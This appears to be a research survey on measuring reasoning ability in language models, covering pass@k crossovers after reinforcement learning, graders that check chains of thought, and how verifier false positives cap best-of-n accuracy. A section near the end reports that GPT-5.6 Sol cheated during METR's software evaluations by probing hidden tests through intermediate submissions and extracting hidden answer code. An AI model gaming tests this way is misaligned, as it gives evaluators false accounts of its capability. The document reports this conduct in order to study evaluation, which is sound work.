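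In one AIME problem about a rhombus, the base model wrongly assumes that the rhombus is a square and still gets the correct answer, 480. In another, it sets up a calculation with several wrong entries, writes "after calculating the values" and gives the correct answer, 104, without calculating anything. That could be luck, or the model may have seen the answer in its training data. AIME 2025 is better evidence because its problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

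Wen and colleagues also explain how training that rewards only correct answers could improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts at a problem use sound reasoning, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 5% of the rest. Then 82% of the rewarded attempts are sound, and training makes sound reasoning more common. The argument is weaker for very hard problems. If only one attempt in 10,000 is sound and 0.1% of the others reach the right answer, about 92% of the rewarded attempts are unsound. Wen and colleagues accept that training may sometimes reinforce faulty reasoning.

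### Whether the grader notices errors

The grader is itself a language model, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They checked some of its verdicts by hand on difficult problems, and grading three times removes some random mistakes. But if the grader consistently misses a certain kind of error, it will probably miss it all three times.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested this by putting errors into 720 correct solutions. The original grader and two larger models then judged the edited solutions, using the original prompt with small additions. The table shows how often each model accepted them by majority verdict.

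| Solution | Original grader | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| one number changed in the middle | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| the same wrong answer put in throughout | 62% | 54% | 25% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no detectable effect on acceptance, and deleting the last quarter lowered it by only 3 to 8 percentage points. The two larger graders rejected many solutions with a wrong final answer, but they accepted more of them when the reasoning contained the same wrong answer, so they seem mostly to check whether the reasoning and the answer agree. The original grader accepted most wrong answers either way. Accepting wrong answers doesn't directly affect CoT-Pass@K, since the answer key has already removed those solutions, but it is a bad sign for a grader meant to find subtler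 errors.

The grading may still be useful despite the audit. A lenient reader might forgive a single changed number, and the edited solutions came from newer models that write long, careful reasoning. On Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues studied, the graders rejected enough solutions that CoT-Pass@64 was on average 19.7 points below pass@64. Four different graders agreed on this average to within two points. On newer models the gap was only 4.1 points.

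A grader that checks whether the reasoning and the answer agree may well catch a crude guess, where the answer is a number attached to an unrelated calculation. It would probably miss a plausible argument with one false step. The trained model's lead under CoT-Pass@K is therefore reasonable evidence that it makes fewer crude guesses, but much weaker evidence that its reasoning is correct.

### Requiring a minimum share of successes

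Dragoi and colleagues require repeated success instead of checking the reasoning. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which the per-attempt success rate p is at least τ. With τ = 0.2, for example, a problem counts as solved if at least a fifth of attempts are correct. This applies the success view of ability to a whole benchmark, with an explicit threshold.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

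pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

For k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so the area under the Cover@τ curve is pass@1. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. At k = 1,024, 99% of it falls on thresholds below 0.0045, so the score measures almost nothing about how reliably a model solves a problem. If one model has the higher Cover@τ at every threshold, it also has the higher pass@k at every k. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can have the higher pass@k at every k and still have the lower Cover@τ at high thresholds.

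Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reinforcement learning methods. They tested the resulting models on integration problems and on five other kinds of math problem that differed from the training problems.

| Training method | Integration, τ = 0.2 | Integration, τ = 0.8 | Other problems, τ = 0.2 | Other problems, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.7% | 39.7% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
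| GRPO | 66.0% | 48.7% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 57.7% | 48.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 60.0% | 55.7% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 62.0% | 56.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 51.7% | 34.0% | 20.9% | 11.9% |

GRPO leads on integration at the low threshold, but KL-Cov and PPO overtake it at the high one. On the other problems, GSPO moves from fifth place to second. On the probability problems that differed from the training set, the starting model had the highest pass@k at large k. Its Cover@τ was similarly strong for thresholds below 0.01 but much lower at 0.025, so its advantage came from problems that it solved less than about once in 40 attempts. Cover@τ can't show whether those successes were guesses because, like pass@k, it is computed only from final answers.

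### Telling luck from a low rate of skill

The table shows the chance that each measure counts a problem as solved after 1,024 attempts, for two hypothetical problems with answers from 0 to 999. On the first, the model is right once in a thousand attempts, always by guessing. On the second, it is right once in a hundred attempts, and nine in ten of those correct answers come from sound reasoning.

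| Measure | Rate of 0.001, all guesses | Rate of 0.01, mostly sound |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1,024 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| success in at least 20% of attempts | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| at least 5 successes | 0.4% | 97.5% |
| CoT-Pass@1,024, perfect grader | 0 | over 99.9% |
| CoT-Pass@1,024, grader that accepts half of all flawed reasoning | 40% | over 99.9% |

Pass@k usually credits the model with both problems, and a threshold of 20% credits it with neither. A threshold slightly above the guessing rate separates the two well. Five successes in 1,024 attempts is a rate of about 0.5%, which a random guesser rarely reaches. Checking the reasoning also works, but only if the grader rejects nearly all flawed solutions, because a large k gives it many chances to accept one by mistake.

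The low threshold is the more dependable of the current fixes because it needs no grader, but it does need the right guessing rate for each problem. A success rate of 0.01 is ten times what random guessing would achieve, but it might be no better than an informed guess if the answer is a common one such as 2. A method based on Yue and colleagues' filter could measure the guessing rate by having the model answer without reasoning and counting how often it is right.

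Counting successes can't always distinguish reasoning from guessing. A model might solve a problem by sound reasoning once in a thousand attempts and give the same wrong answer in the other 999. Its success rate would equal a random guesser's, and only someone who read the successful solution, or a reliable proof checker, could tell the difference.

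## When the overtaking is statistically real, and what causes it

Many published crossovers involve gaps of only a few percentage points, which can arise by chance. In the single-author preprint *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) presents a test for telling real crossovers from noise, then examines individual problems to find out what causes the real ones.

### Testing the whole curve

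Papers that report any uncertainty usually give each value of k its own error bar. But a crossover requires the trained model to be both ahead at one value of k and behind at a larger one. With 128 values on a curve, there are many chances for an error bar to fall on the wrong side of zero by accident. Neighbouring values aren't independent checks either, because their estimates come from the same outputs. A few problems that happen to go badly for the trained model can put its curve below the base model's for fifty values in a row.

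Yang's test has both models attempt the same problems and works with the difference between them:

1. For each problem and each k, subtract the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's. The average over all problems is the difference curve.
2. Multiply each problem's deviation from that average by a random number, using the same number at every k, and record how far the average curve moves. Repeat this 4,000 times.
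3. Draw a band around the difference curve just wide enough to cover movements of this size at every k at once, 95% of the time.

The test confirms a crossover if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k. A common alternative, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the separate tests but requires stronger evidence from each. This is too strict when the values are correlated. In simulations based on one of the models, the correction detected a real loss 11% of the time, compared with 22% for Yang's method.

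Yang applied the test to nine public models trained with RLVR, at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per attempt. Half of the 1,000 problems came from MATH-500 and half from the training data of DeepScaleR, one of the nine models. The curves visibly crossed for six models, including all four that Yue and colleagues had also studied. Only one, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, passed the test, with a band that fell below zero only from k = 114 and by less than 0.1 percentage points. After a correction for running several tests, none passed.

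The test often misses small effects, so this doesn't show that the published crossovers were accidents. In a simulation of the evaluation of ProRL, the model from the best-known paper on long training, the test confirmed a true crossover only 14% of the time. Three of the trained Qwen2.5 models scored 1.7 to 2.5 points below their base models at k = 128, the same direction that Yue and colleagues reported. Yang also used a different mix of problems.

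Adding problems makes the loss much easier to detect than adding attempts does. For DeepScaleR, under a strict threshold, a million outputs would detect the loss 88% of the time if spread over 4,000 problems, but 49% of the time if spread over 1,000. The loss comes from a few per cent of the problems, and a small set may contain too few of them.

### The token limit

An attempt that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Base models often write longer or less focused solutions than their trained versions, so a low limit can reduce their scores more. Yang tested DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits.

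| Token limit | Base model's outputs cut off | Trained model's outputs cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | visible, not confirmed |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | confirmed |

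More than half of the lead at k = 1 disappeared when a higher limit let the base model finish its answers. The low limit had also hidden the crossover, because it cut off some attempts in which the base model would have reached a correct answer.

A token limit can also have the opposite effect and put the trained models behind. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, about half of the base model's outputs and 61% to 82% of the trained models' outputs were cut off, and both trained models scored below the base model at every k up to 64. At 8,000 tokens, neither showed a confirmed loss. The limit probably matters little for the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found in the larger Qwen2.5 models, because in Yang's tests even an 8,000-token limit cut off less than 2% of those base models' outputs.

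To avoid both the token limit and the overlap with training data, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any in DeepScaleR's training set, and ran four trained models and their base models with about 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts per problem.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Crossover confirmed | 95% interval for the first k at which it is behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
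| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes | 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes | 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | no | 34 or more, possibly never |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | no | 6 or more, possibly never |

The smaller base model still ran out of tokens in 7.8% of its attempts. Counting some of those attempts as correct would increase its advantage at large k but reduce the trained model's lead at small k, and a crossover requires both. DeepScaleR's crossover remains even if up to 83% of those attempts are counted as correct.

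Despite its long training, ProRL solved fewer of these problems in 128 attempts than its base model did. The results for the two larger models show that a crossover isn't inevitable, but they don't show that size prevents it, because these models also differ from the smaller ones in training data and method. The larger models might also fall behind their base models at a k above 128.

### Same starting rate, opposite results

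A simple explanation of the crossover is that training raises the success rate on problems the base model often solves and lowers it on those it rarely solves. If so, two problems with the same success rate before training should have about the same rate afterward.

In Yang's data, problems that the base model solves equally often often have different solve rates after training. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Chance can't explain this difference, since ProRL solved the first problem 53 times in one half of its attempts and 52 times in the other. In all 20 comparisons tested, which included programming problems and other model families, Yang found that the new solve rates varied more than they would if they depended only on the old rates.

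One likely reason is that the base model's errors cluster on a few wrong answers for some problems but not for others. Suppose the base model answers each of two problems correctly 10% of the time. On the first, its errors are spread over 90 different answers with 1% each. On the second, one wrong answer has 60% and 30 others have 1% each. Training that sharpens the distribution makes likely answers more likely, and a simple version of this is to square every probability and rescale. That raises the correct answer to 53% on the first problem and lowers it to 3% on the second. Real training also rewards correct answers directly, so this example shows only part of what happens.

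Uneven results like these lower pass@k at large k even when the average success rate rises. On the two AIME problems, the average success rate rose from 11% to 41%, but the average pass@128 fell from almost 100% to 50%. If the success rate had risen to 41% on both problems, the average pass@128 would have stayed at almost 100%.

### The locked problems

When each model makes exactly 128 attempts at each problem, pass@128 is the share of problems it solved at least once. The difference between two models' scores is the number of newly solved problems minus the number of lost ones, divided by the total. DeepScaleR lost 33 of the 1,060 problems and newly solved 12, so the difference is −21/1,060, or −2.0 percentage points. ProRL also lost 33 and newly solved 11.

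Yang calls the lost problems "locked" and puts their share at 2% to 3% in the pairs with a crossover. Among the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once, DeepScaleR never solved 59% and ProRL never solved 44%. On the rest, the typical success rate rose sevenfold. But some of these losses must be due to chance, because if training left a problem's success rate at 1 in 128, another 128 attempts would all fail 37% of the time.

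Yang also shows that the crossover disappears after removing the locked problems, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing every loss and keeping every gain can't leave a negative difference at k = 128. Yang makes a fairer comparison with a fitted model, replacing the varied outcomes at each starting rate with their average. ProRL's crossover then disappears, while DeepScaleR's moves from k = 23 to k = 51. Uneven outcomes therefore explain all of ProRL's crossover and part of DeepScaleR's.

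The best evidence for locking comes from the outputs. Over 99% of the attempts on locked problems finished normally with an answer in the required form, and Yang found no correct answers that the verifier had missed. In the tests with 32,000 tokens, a single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of attempts on locked problems, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that weren't locked. In about half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. In an earlier test of ProRL with 16,000 tokens, 22 of 1,000 problems seemed locked, but only 13 (1.3%) still had no success after 4,352 attempts each.

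For each of nine locked problems, Yang then gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model. With up to 128 tokens of help, ProRL never reached the right answer. With 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution in these cases, it succeeded in 44 of 256 attempts. On one problem, where the correct answer is 179/250, 125 of 128 attempts gave 89/125. In a printed example, the model's reasoning finds the overlap between regions that the correct answer depends on, then expresses doubt about the calculation and returns to 89/125.

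### How training narrows the outputs

The losses begin with the way GRPO learns from small groups of attempts, often eight per problem:

1. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group's average, so the group gives no signal. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that this happens 92% of the time at a success rate of 0.01 and 43% of the time at 0.1.
2. Groups with both right and wrong answers do change the model. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, show that in a simple version of GRPO the weight on a problem is proportional to p(1 − p). A problem with p = 0.5 therefore gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.01.
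3. All problems share the same network, so updates from the easier ones also change the outputs on hard ones. Correct solutions tend to resemble each other, and reinforcing them concentrates the model on fewer kinds of output.

The problems that Yang found locked for DeepScaleR were not in its training set, so the algorithm never sampled a group of answers to them. The model must have lost them because training on other problems changed the network they share. Rare successes can't be the whole explanation either, because at the starting success rate of the two AIME problems, a group of eight answers would contain a correct one 60% of the time. Yang's results also contradict the assumption in Zhou's model that training raises the success rate to 100% on every problem that starts above some threshold and reduces it to zero on every other problem.

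Yang measured this narrowing in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training it with four versions of GRPO and, separately, by fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem. GRPO reduced this to between 4.0 and 4.4, and fine-tuning to 8.6. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and were 10 to 17 problems behind at k = 4,096. The test confirmed the crossover for only one of them, and at k = 4,096 the uncertainty bands for all four differences included zero. The fine-tuned model was 24 problems ahead of the base model, and its whole band was above zero. This agrees with the earlier finding that learning from good solutions can widen coverage.

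Training too long on problems the model already solves may make the narrowing worse. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. By the end, it solved 64% of those problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

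They argue that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem has no room to improve, because a success rate of one in eight makes pass@256 practically 100%. This is usually right, but the one success may be luck. A model with a 0.002 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts 1.6% of the time, and its pass@256 on that problem is only 40%.

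Yuan and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number became unsolvable. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has made real gains on some problems. But some of the apparent gains will be due to chance, since a problem whose success rate per attempt stays at 0.001 has a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256 attempts.

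### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. With one training method, Yuan and colleagues stopped after 5 epochs instead of 20, which raised pass@256 on the Minerva problems from 77.9% to 79.4%, closer to the base model's 80.9%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

They also propose Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by how much raising its success rate is expected to improve pass@k. With their settings, the weight is 6.0 for a problem with no successes in eight attempts, 2.1 for one success, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. Problems with four or more are excluded. GRPO can't learn from groups with no successes, so they use a reward of −1 for wrong answers, which makes the sampled wrong answers less likely. On MATH-500 and two harder sets, the method raised pass@1 by 9 to 13 points and kept pass@256 within half a point of the base model's. On AIME 2025,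 which has only 30 problems, pass@256 was 53% for the base model, 47% after GRPO and 63% with the new method, or 16, 14 and 19 problems solved.

Decugis and colleagues found that when training suppresses wrong answers too strongly, models learn quickly and their outputs stay varied, as measured by entropy (how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens), but pass@100 still eventually falls. Their method, FADE, adjusts the balance between rewarding successes and suppressing failures during training. In their tests on programming and mathematics, it gave the best combination of accuracy and diversity for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

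Zhou instead changes the training on hard problems, defined as those where none of eight answers sampled from the base model is correct. On these problems, the method replaces the usual update with a penalty for moving away from the base model. On a set of olympiad-level problems, average pass@256 was 69.1% for the base model, 68.3% after GRPO and 73.0% with Zhou's method. Pass@1 also improved.

These results need independent confirmation. Zhou reports that GRPO lost 654 of the hard but solvable problems and only 201 problems overall, which can't both be true of the same set. Zhou also reports training the first GRPO run for 1,000 steps, but its pass@1 and pass@256 scores on two sets of problems match, to the decimal, those of Yue and colleagues after 150 steps. Separate runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

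### What it means to lose an ability

Suppose training lowers the success rate on a problem from 0.01 to 0.0001. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts then falls from 92% to 2.5%, while the chance of success in a single attempt falls by less than one percentage point.

The solution has become a hundred times rarer, so the model would need about 25,700 attempts to regain its 92% chance of finding it. If "can solve it" means having at least a 50% chance within 256 attempts, the model needs a success rate of 0.0027 per attempt, and it has lost the ability. If 10,000 attempts are allowed, it needs a rate of only 0.00007, and it still has the ability.

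Some of the locked problems may be a more serious loss. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model still has an ability if a better prompt would bring it out. But on five of the nine problems in Yang's experiment, the model got no right answers in 32 attempts, even when given 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. Where that much help did work, the model was finishing a solution that the base model had mostly written, so its success is weak evidence that it could still solve the problem by itself.

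## How success in best-of-n depends on the verifier

Best-of-n means drawing n attempts at a task and submitting the one that a verifier ranks highest. It fails if no attempt is correct, or if the verifier ranks a wrong attempt above every correct one. Its success rate equals pass@n if the verifier is perfect, but can be far lower with an imperfect one.

### Correct answers that nobody picks

Brown and colleagues measured the difference on 128 problems from MATH. They sampled 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried three ways of choosing one: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a majority vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. That method therefore missed a correct answer among the 10,000 on 57%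 of the problems.

A majority vote is bound to level off, because a correct answer that turns up ten times in 10,000 can't outvote a wrong one that turns up thousands of times. The reward model could have picked out rare correct answers, and it ranked highly on the reasoning section of a public leaderboard, but its results also stopped improving at around 100 attempts. The correct solutions were probably recognisable. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct answers to GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. Even on problems where at most 10% of attempts were correct, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key.

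Larger datasets show a similar plateau. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied 185 stored sets of answers with verifier scores. In the median set, the accuracy of the top-scoring answer came within about 3 percentage points of its best value by the tenth attempt. They add that people usually choose n after looking at the whole curve, so the error margins must hold at every n at once. For 100 questions and up to 64 attempts, guaranteeing a margin of 3 points took 192,000 generated answers with a standard method and 79,133 with theirs.

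### The precision ceiling

Suppose a model's output on a task is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share T of the correct outputs and a share F of the wrong ones, so that F is its false-positive rate. An output is then both correct and accepted with probability pT, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)F. The chance that an accepted output is correct is therefore:

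pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make an accepted output any more likely to be correct.

With p = 0.001, T = 1 and F = 0.01, the ceiling is about 9%, because a thousand attempts contain on average one correct output and about ten wrong ones that the verifier also accepts.

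Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of submitting a correct answer with n attempts, if the system picks at random among the accepted outputs and submits nothing when there are none. Writing s for pT + (1 − p)F, the probability that the verifier accepts an output, it is:

(pT / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The table applies this to a task with p = 0.001 and verifiers that accept every correct output.

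| Attempts | Perfect verifier (pass@n) | F = 0.0001 | F = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 60.7% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

With ten attempts, these verifiers produce indistinguishable results. Iyengar proves that the loss from wrong acceptances is at most n × F, so it is small when n is far below 1/F.

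The ceiling is high only if F is well below p. For p = 0.001, a ceiling of 50% requires an F of about 0.001, and a ceiling of 95% requires the verifier to accept no more than about one wrong output in 19,000. Rejecting correct outputs does less harm. If F is zero, a verifier that rejects half the correct outputs only doubles the average number of attempts, from 1,000 to 2,000.

### Verifiers that give scores

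Many verifiers score each output, and the user sets the score needed to pass. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses drawing outputs until one passes such a threshold. This takes 1/s draws on average. For p = 0.001, T = 1 and F = 0.01, that is 91 draws, compared with 1,000 for a perfect verifier. Sampling ends sooner with the imperfect verifier because the first output it accepts is usually wrong.

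Suppose we sample outputs until one passes the verifier's threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both T, the chance that a correct output passes, and F, the chance that a wrong one does. As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches a limit that depends on p, the chance that a single output is correct, and on the ratio of T to F at the strictest thresholds. If p is 0.001, that ratio must be 999 for accuracy to reach 50%. Best-of-n has the same limit, but Dorner and colleagues prove that, under weak assumptions, sampling until an output passes is more accurate for the same average number of attempts.

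They also show that results with few attempts generally can't predict results with many. With few attempts, accuracy depends on how well the verifier screens out the worst outputs, but with many it depends on how well the verifier ranks the very best. Even if a stricter threshold always improves the ratio of T to F, early results are consistent with either no further gain or eventual perfect accuracy. On one GSM8K question, verifiers that gave similar accuracy with few attempts diverged widely with more.

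Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, find a similar plateau using a different method. They limit how far the distribution of submitted answers may depart from what the model normally writes, and measure how far each sampling method falls short of the best result possible within that limit. As the limit loosens, the shortfall first grows, then may shrink if the verifier is good enough, and finally stays constant. For a system that submits the first accepted output, the constant shortfall is 1 minus the precision ceiling.

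The best threshold depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar studied software repairs by a coding agent, using a language model to estimate the probability that each repair was correct. With one run per task, submitting only repairs rated 0.5 or higher lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the threshold discarded some correct repairs and there was no second run to replace them. Iyengar's planning method used no threshold for one run, a lenient threshold for two runs, and a stricter threshold for four or more.

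A score that works well on one kind of task may work badly on another. With 4 to 64 attempts per question, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of verifiers gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for language models acting as judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same score gave about 43%, while a single call to a judge gave 46% to 49%.

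### Why a weak model may never catch up

In 2024, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* measured this ceiling for computer programs. The verifier was the ordinary unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ decided whether an accepted program was correct. Each model made at least 200 attempts per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. An accepted program also turned decimals into whole numbers, an error the ordinary tests missed because their lists contained only whole numbers.

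A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs failed the stricter tests. If 70% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct and a strong model gets 80% right on its first attempt, the weak model can't match it with any number of attempts. Some of the models couldn't match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy for this reason. Most of the effect came from programming problems whose tests were poor, so better tests would probably reduce it.

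Iyengar found an apparently opposite pattern in the false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs that pass the ordinary tests. Across 17 models on HumanEval, this rate rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible, because a strong model makes fewer mistakes but its mistakes are harder to catch. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program, then at those false-positive rates about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

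At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models also accepted more wrong answers from a stronger model. The effect disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Tests that a program either passes or fails have no such threshold to adjust.

Extra attempts can also do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. In the example with p = 0.001 and F = 0.01, ten attempts produce a correct submission 1% of the time, a wrong one about 10% of the time and otherwise nothing. With a thousand attempts, the system almost always submits something, and it is wrong 91% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* gave each correct submission a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models it examined, even if attempts were free. At a high enough penalty,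 the best number was zero.

Such small finite numbers arise only over a mixture of tasks. On a single task, every accepted output has the same chance of being right, so if accepting one is worthwhile, more attempts are always better. Suppose instead that half the tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.001, with F = 0.01 for both. After five attempts, the system has accepted an answer for 97% of the easy tasks, and 99% of those answers are right. Nearly all answers accepted later are for the hard tasks, and 91% of those are wrong. The size of this effect varied between models in the programming experiments, and the paper found no clear reason why.

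### Successes that took many attempts

Needing many attempts to get an accepted answer is evidence that p is low, and a low p makes the accepted answer more likely to be wrong. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematical problems in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get an accepted answer after earlier rejections, then had human experts and two language models recheck a random sample of the accepted answers. The table shows the share each judged wrong.

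| Attempts needed | Human experts | DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35.0% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49.0% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The trend matches the formula. Both language models judged far fewer answers wrong than the experts did. The data stop at eight attempts, so they don't give an error rate for a success that took a thousand. If the verifier's false-positive rate is about the same on harder problems, the error rate should keep rising.

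Rao and colleagues studied training, where developers often sample many answers and teach the model to prefer an accepted one. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 2 to 16 tripled the training examples for one Llama model, but its average score on five mathematics tests fell from 21.7% to 20.7%. They attribute this to lucky guesses.

### Checking the same answer again

Repeating a check helps only if the repetitions make different mistakes. A majority vote makes the most common verdict more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. If 30% of judges would accept a wrong answer, a majority of nine independent judges will accept it only 10% of the time. If 80% would accept it, a majority of nine will accept it 98% of the time.

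Iyengar shows that moving from one check to k checks lowers the precision ceiling exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. The test of this condition used verdicts from eight language models, with one model chosen at random for each check.

| Change from one check to a majority of nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
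| acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| tasks on which the ceiling fell | 61% | – |
| tasks on which the ceiling rose | – | 86% |
| average ceiling | 71.7% to 71.8% | 56.9% to 63.8% |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of the eight judges, so extra checks were not worth the money. On GPQA, extra checks raised the share of correct submissions by 1.2 percentage points with 4 attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

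A stricter rule is to accept an answer only if every check accepts it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses this rule for proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Adding checks catches more errors but also rejects more correct proofs, which is often worthwhile when correct outputs are rare. Suppose p = 0.001 and each check accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. One check gives a ceiling of 0.9%. Three independent checks raise it to 42%, although they reject more than a quarter of the correct outputs. But if 1% of wrong outputs pass every check, the ceiling stays below 10% however many checks there are.

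### When the model exploits the scorer

A model can raise the false-positive rate by looking for weaknesses in the scorer. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed information about the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR counts such runs.

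| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its task set. Counting cheating runs as failures is also a problem because the model might have been able to do those tasks honestly. METR notes that the prompt and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI.

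### Which one-in-a-thousand successes are usable

An imperfect verifier can still be a useful filter. With p = 0.001, T = 1 and F = 0.01, the verifier accepts about 11 of a thousand attempts on average. Someone who can reliably recognise a correct output then has to examine about 11 candidates instead of 1,000, and still has a 63% chance of finding a correct one. Whether a rare success is usable therefore depends mostly on how much work the reliable final check takes.

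| Output | Available check | Is a one-in-a-thousand success usable? |
|---|---|---|
| formal proof | proof checker | yes, for the price of the attempts |
| program | unit tests | yes, if the tests are very strict or someone reviews the accepted programs |
| proof in ordinary language | expert or language model | only if an expert checks the candidates |
| essay | reader's judgement | only if someone is willing to read a great many |
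| laboratory plan | experiment | only if experiments are cheap or a good filter exists |

For formal proofs, the false-positive rate is practically zero, and a thousand attempts give close to the full 63% chance of success. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the theorem someone wanted to prove. A person can check this once, before sampling.

Unit tests vary widely in reliability. At the false-positive rates that Iyengar measured on HumanEval, from 1.5% to 31%, the ceiling where p = 0.001 would range from about 6% down to 0.3%. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had "flaky" tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on another, so some programs passed only on lucky runs. Tests can also reject correct programs. In CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests, in some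 cases because the tests allowed only one of several valid outputs. When the tests are good, repeated sampling can save money. When SWE-bench Lite's tests were used to choose the repair, five attempts per problem with a cheap model solved 29.6% of the problems for about $11, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

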